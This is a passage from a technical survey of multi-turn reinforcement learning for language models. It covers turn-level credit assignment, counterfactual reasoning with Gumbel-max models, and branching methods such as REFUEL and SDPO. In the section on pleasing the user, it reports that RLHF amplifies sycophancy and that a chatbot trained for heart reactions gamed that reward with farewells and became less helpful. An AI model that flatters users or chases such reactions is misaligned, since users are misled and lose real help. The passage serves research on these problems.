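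With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one of the three advantage estimators tested, crediting every turn with the whole outcome gave 29.1% accuracy at math tutoring, and the normalised version of ITPO raised this to 32.5%. Dividing the outcome among the turns at random reached 30.0%, so some of that gain may not come from better credit assignment. In medical consultations, the normalised version raised the diagnosis score from 65.1 to 69.2, while the random division lowered it to 63.2. ITPO's rewards also matched human experts' choices of the best or worst turn in 47 of 64 cases, and the normalised version's matched in 48. Random choice would match in 16, and Gemini 3.0 Pro matched in 58.

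Like whole-conversation DPO, ITPO has no term for the user's luck, so a cooperative user can still raise the rewards of the model's turns.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulated user's emotional state instead. After each model turn, the simulator updates two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model. The turn's reward is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the rise in the relationship score, divided by 100. The algorithm subtracts the conversation's average turn reward, multiplies the result by 15 and adds it to the GRPO advantage, which is based on the user's final state. In a two-turn conversation, suppose the first turn lowers negative emotion by 20 and raises the relationship score by 10, and the second raises negative emotion by 10 and lowers the relationship score by 10. The rewards are 0.15 and −0.10,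 so the adjustments are +1.875 and −1.875.

Subtracting the average reaction keeps a user who warms steadily to everything from adding credit to every turn, but a single lucky swing in mood still counts for the turn before it. The average also breaks the rule for baselines, because it includes reactions that the turn itself influenced. If a good opening improves every later exchange as much as the first, its adjustment doesn't change, and the opening gets credit for the improvement only through the final outcome.

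The method nevertheless worked well on Zhu and colleagues' own benchmark, where 0 means the user's state has not changed and 100 is a realistic good result. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4. Without the turn rewards the score reached −4.9, and with turn rewards but no centring it reached +10.0. The improvement carried over to a different user simulator from the one used in training, with which the score rose from −23.7 to +16.6.

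### Pleasing the user or helping

Users may react well to bad help. A customer who is certain that the router is broken, when the fault is in the laptop, may welcome a model that agrees. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn to score agreement highly, which the policy then amplifies. Rewarding users' favourable replies could create the same incentive directly.

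A test with real users supports this concern. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which messages from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji, then used its scores to train versions of the chatbot. They compared these in a randomised experiment with at least a million prompts each. The version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them, but its score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%.

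A user's reaction can reward the wrong turn. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The user may have been thanking the chatbot for the earlier turns, but the reward model learned to favour the farewell. It also sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them.

This problem affects FACA less because FACA also checks whether the task succeeded. The simulator is also given the user's goal and instructed to confirm right proposals and challenge wrong ones. Real users often can't tell whether a proposal is right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even in simulation the labels can reward unnecessary questions and punish correct refusals. They limit the weight on reactions to 0.5 to reduce this risk, but don't claim to remove it.

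This limit can be too high. Suppose agreeing with the customer's wrong diagnosis leads to success 40% of the time, and correcting it leads to success 60% of the time. Customers confirm 90% of the agreeing messages and 40% of the corrections, and challenge the rest. If the model agrees half the time and corrects half the time, the outcome term gives corrections an average advantage of +0.20 in a large group. At a weight of 0.5, the reaction term adds −0.26 to corrections, so the model learns to agree. The same happens at any weight above about 0.38. FACA's higher success rates suggest that such cases did not dominate its benchmarks, but such cases might be more common among customers who diagnose their own problems.

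The objection applies more directly to EIBench, where even the final outcome is the user's emotional state. In its Defense scenarios, the model must hold a boundary under pressure while keeping the user willing to talk. All 15 models that Zhu and colleagues compared scored below zero on these scenarios, although most did well at comforting users and building rapport. After training, Qwen3-8B improved from −21.4 to +0.2, which means the user no longer ended up more upset or distrustful. But the scoring formula does not separately measure whether the model kept its boundary.

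Another approach uses the content of the user's reply instead of how favourable it is. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) shows a model the user's reply and recomputes the probability of each token in the model's previous turn. Tokens get positive credit if they become more probable and negative credit if they become less so. In the paper's example, the model answers a yes-or-no question with a full sentence, and the user objects that they wanted only "yes" or "no". The method then penalises the superfluous words.

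Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations, which raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-parameter version improved from 37.9% to 46.1% on the same test but got slightly worse at hard math and coding prompts. They show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the hidden preferences of the user in the conversation, so it would favour agreement if that user preferred it to a correct diagnosis.

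## What the same user would have said to a different message

The second support customer closed the window after the model asked a question. We can't tell from the message's advantage whether this customer would have stayed if the model had answered at once, because the advantage averages over all the users who might have written the same history. We would need the customer's counterfactual reply, which is what this same user would have said to a different message in the same conversation. A developer can measure average effects by sending different messages to different users, but can't observe how one user would reply to two different messages at the same moment.

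### Replies as functions of hidden draws

A structural causal model gives the question a precise meaning. It describes each reply as

u = f(h, m, ε),

where h is the history, m is the model's message, ε is a hidden random draw and f is a fixed function. The draw stands for everything else that shapes the reply, such as the user's mood or a distraction in the room. Together, h, m and ε determine the reply completely, and the message has no influence on ε.

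Computing a counterfactual takes three steps. We first infer which values of ε could have produced the user's actual reply, and how probable each one is. We then replace m with another message, m′. Finally, we compute f(h, m′, ε) for the inferred values of ε. To estimate an average effect, we skip the first step and draw ε from the whole population.

The first step can change the answer a great deal. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, imagine a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. A court wants to know how likely she would have been to survive if the insurer had paid. If she died soon after the refusal, her cancer was probably aggressive, and scans would have been less likely to save her than to save a patient who died years later. Similarly, the support customer's complaint is evidence of impatience,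 which would also have made an immediate answer less likely to succeed.

### Why data cannot settle the answer

Suppose users reply favourably to message A with probability 0.6 and to message B with probability 0.5. One user received B and replied favourably. How likely is it that this user would also have replied favourably to A?

Each user belongs to one of four types, depending on how they would reply to each message. An experiment reveals only that 60% of users would like A and 50% would like B. Many mixtures of the four types fit those totals, including these three:

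| | Least overlap | Independent draws | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Favourable to A only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Favourable to B only | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Favourable to neither | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a user who liked B would like A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average effect of A instead of B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At least 10% of users must like both messages, because 60% like A and 50% like B, which adds up to 110%. At most 50% can like both, because only 50% like B. Among users who like B, the share who also like A is therefore between 0.2 and 1. More conversations would make the two percentages more precise but would not narrow this range, because each user replies to only one of the messages. The average effect is the same in every column.

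Uncertainty about the percentages widens the range. If we know each percentage only to within five points, the true values could be 55% and 45%, which would lower the bottom limit from 0.2 to 0. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, calculate limits that allow for both problems at once.

In the running example, 30% of the conversations that open with a question fail. Based on the overall success rates alone, an immediate answer could have succeeded with anywhere from none to all of the users in those failed conversations. Data that record temperament narrow this range. Five sixths of these users are impatient, and an immediate answer could have succeeded with at most 40% of the impatient ones (0.2 out of 0.5). Even if it would have succeeded with all the patient ones, it could have succeeded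 with at most half of these users overall.

### Gumbel-max and counterfactual stability

Getting a single number requires an assumption about how chance enters the reply. Oberst and Sontag (2019) show how much the result depends on this assumption in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. In their example, one action leads to four outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and another leads to the same outcomes with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. A program can draw an outcome by laying the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picking a random point.

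Suppose the first action led to the second outcome, so the point lay between 0.25 and 0.50. With the other action, the same point gives the third outcome. But a program that placed the fourth outcome before the third would give the fourth instead, and both programs produce identical data. The first program's result also looks odd, because the other action made the third outcome less likely and left the second as likely as before.

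Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that excludes such answers, called counterfactual stability. Let p be the probabilities of the possible replies after the message that the user received, and p′ the probabilities after the alternative. If the user gave reply i, the counterfactual reply cannot be a different reply j whenever

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ.

A reply can therefore change only to one whose probability rose more, or fell less, in proportion.

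The Gumbel-max rule satisfies this condition. For each possible reply j, it draws a number v between 0 and 1, computes gⱼ = −log(−log v), and selects the reply with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ. This reproduces the probabilities p exactly. To compute a counterfactual, one keeps the noise values g and replaces p with p′. If the noise was not saved, one can repeatedly draw new sets of values and keep only those that produce the reply the user gave.

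In the example with messages A and B, switching from B to A multiplies the probability of a favourable reply by 1.2 and that of an unfavourable one by 0.8. A user who liked B would therefore certainly have liked A, as the table's last column shows. In the running example, if we apply the rule to success and failure for each temperament, every conversation that failed after a question would also have failed after an immediate answer.

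Haugh and Singal show that stability can allow results that it seems designed to exclude. In their example, patients have a "bad", "better" or "best" outcome with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. If a patient had the "better" outcome without treatment, stability still allows a "bad" outcome with it, and Gumbel-max gives this a probability of about 6%. Haugh and Singal also show that other models satisfy stability, so accepting the condition doesn't require accepting Gumbel-max.

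Lally and colleagues warn that assuming a single model, usually Gumbel-max, can lead to invalid conclusions. But without such assumptions, the limits on the probabilities are often close to 0 and 1, and they get looser over several steps. Lally and colleagues therefore assume stability and a related condition, and calculate limits over all the models that satisfy both.

Another difficulty with conversation is that different messages draw different replies. "Only the laptop" answers a question about devices but makes little sense after a list of six fixes. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives formulas for the case where two actions have no possible outcomes in common. Stability imposes no restriction in that case, and the formulas for a particular reply have the same form as the limits in the example with A and B.

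Gumbel-max still gives an answer in this case, but the answer depends on how we classify replies. If "favourable" is a single category, a user who liked B would like A with probability 1. If every wording is its own category and the two messages have no wordings in common, the noise behind the reply to B doesn't help predict the reply to A, and the probability is 0.6.

### Regenerating text with the same noise

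A language model draws one token at a time, so the rule can apply to each draw. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator at every token, change a word and regenerate the rest with the same noise. In one test, they changed a heroine's name from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve. The plot changed after a few words with fresh noise, but with the same noise the story repeated the original for a sentence and a half. Maeve was then reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had ended up alone.

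In a repeat of the test with 2,000 prompts and two eight-billion-parameter models, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original than drawing fresh noise did. This held even when sampling excluded improbable tokens, a common practice that removes the guarantee of stability.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, infer the noise from text a model has already written. They edited a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, then used the inferred noise to regenerate continuations of Wikipedia sentences that were unrelated to the edit. Even these continuations changed by an edit distance of 10–15%. Small differences accumulate because each changed token alters the probabilities of the tokens after it.

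A developer could use this technique to find out what a simulated user would have written in reply to a different message. The answer would be definite, but a different sampling program with the same token probabilities could produce a different reply. Neither reply would show what a real customer would have written.

### Credit from replaced messages

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses simulated counterfactuals to divide credit for an outcome among an agent's actions. Applied to a finished conversation, the method would replace some of the model's turns with samples from a baseline policy and simulate the new outcome. The contribution of the replaced turns is the original outcome minus the new one.

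To split this among single turns, the method uses the Shapley value from game theory. It imagines replacing the turns one by one in a random order and recording how much each replacement lowers the outcome. A turn's credit is the average over all orders. Li and colleagues prove that this credit meets four requirements:

- An action that did not affect the outcome gets no credit.
- An action that did affect it gets some credit.
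- Of two actions with equal effects, the one whose alternatives were more probable under the baseline gets more credit.
- With the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

The simulation follows the recorded episode from the start. If a turn is due for replacement, the baseline policy writes a new one. For any other turn, the simulation keeps the recorded version if the history still matches the record, and otherwise the current policy writes a new one. The simulation keeps the environment's recorded response if both the history and the action match the record. Otherwise, the simulator draws a new response.

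This relies on the assumption that the draws behind different situations are independent. In the example with A and B, it selects the column with a probability of 0.6. In a game, the agent may return by chance to a recorded situation and follow the record again. A conversation can't return to the record once a message changes, because its history contains every earlier message, so the rest of the simulated conversation is a fresh continuation.

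How much noise this removes depends on what the simulator holds fixed. In the running example, suppose the developer makes one replacement per conversation, using the current policy as the baseline. If the simulator also redraws the user's temperament, the average squared credit is 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.24 from subtracting the overall average. If the temperament stays fixed because it is part of the simulator's starting state, it falls to 0.19.

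Li and colleagues also state that multiplying each action's gradient term by its own credit leaves the average update unchanged. However, their proof establishes this for the sum of the credits, and it may not hold for each share. Suppose a chat has two model turns and the second message has an advantage of +0.2. In half of the orders, the simulation replaces the first message before the second. This changes the history, so the recorded second message is already gone and replacing it makes no difference on average. The second message therefore gets an average credit of only +0.1, and the other +0.1 goes to the first. If replacements never match the original wording, the tenth message gets a tenth of its advantage. The sign remains correct, but the model learns more slowly from later turns.

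The main experiment, SkillLuck, has 100 steps. The first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the final action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward, whatever the agent does afterwards. The method correctly gave the final action no credit on the luck branch. Without added noise in the rewards, several older methods learned as well or better. With noise of standard deviation 3, the new method beat all of them, and ordinary policy gradients failed. The new method needed at most a quarter as many episodes, but each episode took twice as much simulation.

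In a second task, where reaching the reward required up to 25 correct choices in a row, the method again needed fewer episodes but did not reduce the total amount of simulation. Li and colleagues tested the method only on small tasks with a limited set of situations, and it requires a simulator that can restart from a chosen point.

Like the advantage, this credit depends on the policy used for comparison. In a small maze, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. Nearly every step earned similar credit when the comparison policy moved at random, but the steps after the door earned almost none when that policy already walked towards its target.

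### Effects that pass through the user

A message can change the outcome by changing what the user says or by changing something outside the conversation. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows how to separate paths like these. In its example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician accepts the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden it and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

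Triantafyllou and colleagues first let the clinician and the AI make the later decisions they would have made after the override, while the patient's body responds to step 10 as it did in the record. This accounts for 0.374 of the effect, or 45.6%. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, passes through the patient's condition. They define this second part as the effect that would be lost if the override had not changed the patient's condition, because measuring each path separately and adding the results does not always give the total.

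Shapley values then divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. If the clinician could have predicted the patient's response but not the AI's reaction, the clinician deserves 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10, because the rest of the effect depended on the AI's later behaviour.

In a conversation, the user can be treated as one agent, the model's later turns as the other, and whatever they are trying to fix as the environment. In the earlier example of a missing detail, asking helps only through the user's reply. An instruction to restart the router, however, may repair the connection without changing what the user says next. Training should count both kinds of benefit, but separating them could help a developer notice a message that raises satisfaction only by flattering the user.

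The split has the same identification problem as any other counterfactual. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that each variable's values have an order and that a higher hidden draw never produces a lower value. Patients' conditions may have a natural order, but users' replies usually don't. Oberst and Sontag's four-outcome example shows that changing the order can change the answer.

### Which purposes need a counterfactual

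Choosing better messages requires only average effects. The model must write its message without seeing the hidden draw, so it can't treat two types of user differently unless the history distinguishes them. Oberst and Sontag also prove that one policy's counterfactual outcomes, averaged over the episodes another policy produced, equal the first policy's expected outcome. In the example with A and B, under Gumbel-max, every user who liked B would have liked A, as would 20% of those who disliked B. Each group contains half of the users, so the average for A is 0.6, which the experiment had already measured.

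Some researchers think decisions should nevertheless depend on counterfactuals. Judea Pearl and collaborators have proposed choosing medical treatments partly by what would have happened to the same patient under the alternative. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided" and defend ordinary decision theory, which compares the expected results of the available treatments.

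Suppose a developer uses the table to decide whether to switch from B to A, and counts each user who would be worse off twice as heavily as each user who would be better off. The switch scores −0.3 with the least overlap, −0.1 with independent draws and +0.1 with the most overlap. In the first two cases the developer would keep B, although A satisfies ten more users in every hundred. If the outcome were survival, keeping B would mean ten more deaths in every hundred people. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) concludes more generally that when the outcome is death, more people will die under the policy that a counterfactual approach selects.

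Someone who thinks harming a user is worse than failing to help one would have to base the decision on an untestable assumption, because no experiment on A and B can reveal which column is true. If something in the history identifies the users whom A would harm, ordinary averages for those histories already show that B is better for them.

Assigning blame or explaining an outcome requires counterfactuals, because both concern what happened in one case. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method for finding a small number of changed actions that could have led to a better outcome, and tests it on data from cognitive behavioural therapy. A developer reviewing a failed support chat might want the same kind of explanation.

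Such an explanation can be useful even when its prediction is false. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients but hid their glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. Standard estimates rated the policy above the one that had treated the patients, although it was worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic, but it identified the 10% of patients who had died and would supposedly have lived under the new policy. One such patient's record showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low.

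When the purpose is to reduce noise, the assumed draws don't have to match the real user's. If a developer simulates replies to both A and B and subtracts the results, the average difference is 0.1 in every column of the table. The variance of a single difference is 0.49 with independent draws and 0.09 with the most overlap, so the developer can choose whichever way of sharing draws gives the most precise estimate.

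## Comparing continuations of the same conversation history

When a program plays the user, a developer can stop a conversation just before a model turn and continue it twice. This is called branching, and the history that both continuations share is the branch point. In the second support chat, for example, the developer could branch just after the customer refuses to say which devices are affected. In one continuation the model sends its general list of six fixes, and in the other it offers a phone call. Both follow the same refusal, so the refusal can't explain why one ends better.

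Suppose the model writes m in one continuation and m′ in the other, the current policy writes all later turns, and the outcomes are R and R′. By the definition of the action value, R averages Q(h, m) and R′ averages Q(h, m′), so

E[R − R′ | h, m, m′] = Q(h, m) − Q(h, m′) = A(h, m) − A(h, m′).

Both conversations continue the same history, so its value, V(h), cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Later advantages and later luck still differ between the two conversations, but they average to zero. The result therefore holds however unpredictable the user is, and it requires only one score per finished conversation.

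*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method called REFUEL on this result. The researchers point out that reward models score whole conversations accurately, but not single turns. If two conversations share the same history up to a given turn, comparing their whole-conversation scores provides evidence about that turn.

### From a pair of outcomes to a new policy

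In each round of REFUEL, the model holds a complete conversation with a simulated user. The program then picks one of the model's turns at random, goes back to the history before that turn, and lets the model and the user continue from there a second time. A reward model scores both finished conversations.

The new policy should raise the average outcome without moving far from the current policy, πₜ. As in the derivation of DPO, the policy that strikes this balance best satisfies

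(1/η) × log(πₜ₊₁(m | h) / πₜ(m | h)) = Q(h, m) − c(h),

where η sets the size of the step and c(h) depends only on the history. Computing c(h) would take a sum over every message the model could write, but subtracting the same equation for m′ removes it. The right-hand side is then Q(h, m) − Q(h, m′). REFUEL replaces this unknown difference with the observed one and minimises the average of

( (1/η) × [log(π(m | h) / πₜ(m | h)) − log(π(m′ | h) / πₜ(m′ | h))] − (R − R′) )².

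Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of its target. Chance events after the branch make individual targets too high or too low, but over many pairs the best fit is the difference in action values. Unlike whole-conversation DPO, REFUEL uses only the log-ratios of the two turns at the branch.

In the running example, the outcomes differ by 0.2 on average when the model asks in one continuation and answers in the other. If η is 1 and the policy asks half the time, the fit raises the log-odds of asking by 0.2, and the new policy asks 55% of the time. After ten such rounds, it would ask 88% of the time. In the first round, half of the pairs provide no training signal because the model makes the same choice in both continuations.

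Gao and colleagues prove that if the regression error is small on average, some round of REFUEL produces a policy nearly as good as any that the training conversations cover. They don't guarantee the best possible policy, because the method includes no step for exploring conversations that the model wouldn't have had anyway.

### Branching from out-of-date histories

A developer could save effort by branching from conversations already in a dataset. But once training changes the model's behavior, it will meet situations that differ from those in the dataset. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct playing the user in conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with those of the starting model on 500 test prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, by turn.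 REBEL is the single-reply version of the same regression.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last turn, old histories | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, last turn, fresh histories | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, any turn, old histories | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL (any turn, fresh histories) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
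| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Fresh histories and training on every turn each added between two and three points to the average. REFUEL did worse than two of the REBEL versions at the first turn but better than all of them from the third turn on. It also beat the much larger Llama model at the last two turns. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the pattern across later turns is better evidence than any single figure.

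In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues fixed the user's messages in advance, so they didn't depend on what the model wrote. On one dataset, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the starting model. REBEL won 73.4% when trained on last turns with fresh histories, but only 34.4% when trained on any turn with old histories. On another dataset, the three figures were much closer, at 82.8%, 80.2% and 78.6%. Training on old histories can therefore do serious harm, but doesn't always. Since the user's replies could not vary in this experiment, part of REFUEL's advantage comes from something other than removing the effect of chance differences in those replies.

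Stored outcomes can also go out of date, even for histories the model still encounters. For example, if a model makes poor use of the answers to its clarifying questions, asking might succeed 40% of the time and answering at once 50%. Branched pairs will then correctly favour answering at once. If the model later learns to use the answers and asking succeeds 70% of the time, the stored pairs will still favour answering at once. Shani and colleagues suspected outdated labels of this kind in their own comparisons of continuations.

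The model's later mistakes lower the value assigned to the question, because an action value includes everything that follows the action. This is mostly an advantage for training, since a model that can't use an answer shouldn't take up the user's time with the question. A developer could have a stronger model write the rest of both continuations, but the comparison would then measure which message works better for the stronger model.

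### The noise that remains

Branching removes only the effect of what happened before the branch point. Branching at the opening turn removes nothing, because all the conversations already share the opening message. In the running example, a pair in which one user gets the question and another gets the immediate answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.46.

If the history at the branch point shows whether the user is patient, the variance is 0.25 for patient users and 0.41 for impatient ones, or 0.33 on average. Branching has removed the 0.13 that was due to differences in users' temperaments. The remaining 0.33 comes from the user's later replies and other later events. The developer can equalise some of these too by giving both continuations the same random draws.

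More continuations reduce the noise further. With n continuations of each message, the difference between the two average outcomes has a variance of 0.46/n, or 0.33/n if the user's patience is already visible. This matters most when the developer needs to know which of two particular messages is better. Before patience is visible, 30% of the preferences based on one continuation of each message favour the worse message. Averaging over four continuations of each lowers this to 22%, and averaging over sixteen lowers it to about 9%.

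For training, it is usually better to branch from more histories than to repeat the same comparison. The effect of asking is itself different for patient and impatient users (0.1 and 0.3), which adds a variance of 0.01 between histories. With N pairs spread evenly over K histories, the estimate of the average effect has a variance of about

0.01/K + 0.33/N.

For a given number of pairs, more repetitions per pair (a larger K) can only help. Repetition makes sense when reaching a history takes a lot of work or when a wrong label would do a lot of harm.

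Several papers reject branching because it requires too much computation. *MICA* (2026), which trains models for emotional-support conversations, states that comparing turns in matched situations would require a number of conversations that grows exponentially with length. Instead, it combines each turn's standardised later return with its standardised immediate reward. The growth is exponential only if every branch branches again. In a ten-turn conversation, two alternatives at every turn of every branch produce 1,024 conversations, while one side branch at each turn of a single conversation adds ten, most of them shorter than the original. REFUEL requires even less computation because it uses one side branch per conversation, which adds three model turns on average to a five-turn conversation.

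### Where to branch

REFUEL chooses the branch point at random, so it is as likely to branch at a greeting as at a decision. A better choice depends on how large the effects are compared with the noise. In the running example, the effect of asking reaches twice its standard error after about 100 pairs for patient users, but after only 19 for impatient users.

The spread of outcomes alone is a poor guide to what the model can learn. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2026) samples several actions at each turn of an attempt and continues only from the highest-scoring ones. It combines this search with a filter that keeps the tasks on which the model's results vary most. The method raised success by up to 15 percentage points on two games and a shopping site. With a simulated user, however, such a filter would favour conversations whose outcomes vary widely but depend entirely on the user's mood,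 so the model can learn nothing from them. At the start of the running example, the variance of outcomes is 0.24, and only 0.01 of it comes from the model's choice. The search has a similar weakness, because it would keep messages that happened to draw a good reply. A developer should instead look for differences between the messages' average outcomes, which takes several continuations of each message.

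*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model choose the branch point. The paper objects to comparing whole conversations because one may score higher due to a change in the other speaker's behaviour. Its setting is SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two characters played by language models pursue private goals, such as agreeing on a price. GPT-4o reads a conversation in which the trained character did badly and picks a turn that mattered and could have been better. The method generates five new continuations from the history before that turn and keeps the best one if it beats the original. GPT-4o then selects the segment of the new conversation that earned the higher score, and training contrasts it with a segment of the same length from the original.

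The conversations this procedure compares share a history, but the comparison is unfair because the loser was chosen because it failed and the winner is the best of five. In the running example, suppose the failed conversation began with the question and all five new ones begin with an immediate answer. At least one of the five will succeed 97% of the time, so the resulting pair will usually favor the immediate answer, even though the question is the better choice. If the failed conversation began with the immediate answer and the new ones all begin with the question, at least one will succeed 99.8% of the time. The label therefore hardly depends on which message is better. Generating new continuations for both messages and comparing their average outcomes would avoid this problem. REFUEL can safely reuse its first conversation because it picks the branch point regardless of the outcome.

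The method still worked well. Starting from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had imitated GPT-4-turbo, Ma and colleagues measured how far characters reached their goals, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the model played both sides:

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.81 |
| Imitating the winning conversations | 7.76 |
| DPO on the first differing turn | 7.95 |
| DPO on whole conversations, generated from the start | 8.29 |
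| Segments of three turns | 8.40 |
| Segments of five turns | 8.34 |
| Segments chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 |

Ma and colleagues generated equal numbers of conversations from the start and from the chosen turn. Those generated from the start scored higher, but training on them worked less well, which supports the case for a shared history. However, crediting only the first differing turn, the one turn to which the branching result applies, did worst of the preference methods. Crediting a longer segment did better, even though its later turns respond to different replies and so can receive credit for the other speaker's luck. Ma and colleagues attribute this gain to optimising several turns together. A negotiating strategy may need several messages to work, and contrasting only the first may teach too little of it.

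### Shared histories in recorded dialogues

*Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) compared preference pairs with and without a shared history more directly. It trained Llama models on word and reference games, such as Taboo and Wordle, in which a program decides whether the players succeeded. The dialogues came from many models. One version of DPO used 10,123 pairs of whole dialogues that started from the same game, one successful and one not. Another used 87,626 pairs of single turns, each pairing a turn from a successful dialogue with an alternative that followed the same history.

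Scores combine how often a model follows the rules with how well it plays. Each cell gives two scores, first on new rounds of the training games, then on games the model had not practised.

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 / 24.6 | 37.2 / 47.4 |
| Imitating successful dialogues | 40.1 / 22.5 | 53.6 / 54.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO on whole dialogues | 32.3 / 19.5 | 36.9 / 45.5 |
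| Imitation, then DPO with shared histories | 33.3 / 21.0 | 38.7 / 50.7 |
| GRPO | 24.9 / 33.9 | not tested |

DPO scored higher with pairs that shared a history in all four comparisons, mostly by one or two points. But that version also had more than eight times as many pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of sharing a history. Both versions of DPO made the models worse than they were after imitation alone.

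Horst and colleagues suspect a known weakness of DPO, which can make the preferred text less probable along with the rejected text. The labels were also poor, because the method treats every turn of a successful dialogue as a good one. They concede that this fails when players have to correct or clarify something. If a Taboo player gives a misleading clue and recovers two turns later, the method still marks the misleading clue as the better choice.

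GRPO was the only method to improve the smaller model on unfamiliar games. It used fresh dialogues generated by the model itself, which shared only the opening. This suggests that fresh data mattered more here than shared histories, although GRPO's different loss may also have contributed.

### Finding matches among ordinary attempts

In some tasks, the agent returns to the same state so often that a developer can compare actions without generating extra continuations. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called GiGPO. The agent attempts one task several times, and the program finds the states that recur within or across attempts. It compares the reward that follows each action with the average for all actions taken from the same state, then adds the difference to the usual GRPO advantage.

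In the paper's example, two attempts at an online shopping task reach the same page of search results. One attempt opens the second item, finds that it is wrong, returns to the page, opens the first item and succeeds. The other moves on to the next page of results and never finds the product. Because later rewards count for less, opening the first item ranks highest, followed by opening the second item and then moving to the next page. The method improved results over GRPO by more than 12% on simulated household tasks and more than 9% on the shopping site, with almost no extra computation.

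Separate conversations almost never reach the same state, because the state is the whole history and two customers with the same fault will describe it in different words.

*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts approximate matches between steps. Xu, Chen and colleagues observe that nearly identical steps receive opposite credit if one attempt later succeeds and the other fails. Their method uses a model that scores similarity of meaning to compare the steps of each failed attempt with those of a successful attempt at the same task. The failed attempt gets extra credit for each step that matches new progress in the successful one. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method succeeded on 93.7% of the household tasks and 74.8% of the shopping tasks, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO.

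In the two support chats, the method would give the opening question some credit even in the failed chat. But it never reduces the credit of a step in a lucky success. It also can't evaluate the general list that followed the refusal, because the successful chat contains nothing like it.

*Not Every User Says It All* (October 2026) presents a method called STAGPO. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what information is missing and what its recent tool calls returned. A fixed rule reduces these notes to a key made up of the pending task, the kinds of detail already known and the result of the last tool call. Two conversations can share a key even if one customer wants a table for two and the other a table for six. STAGPO compares turns with the same key if they come from at least three of the eight attempts at a task.

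In the paper's example, three attempts reach a point where the model has found a restaurant and has the area, type of food and number of people, but not the day. In two attempts, it asks for the day and later succeeds. In the third, it tries to book without the day and fails. The failed booking turn receives −1.09 for doing worse than its group, on top of the −1 that GRPO gives every turn of the failed attempt.

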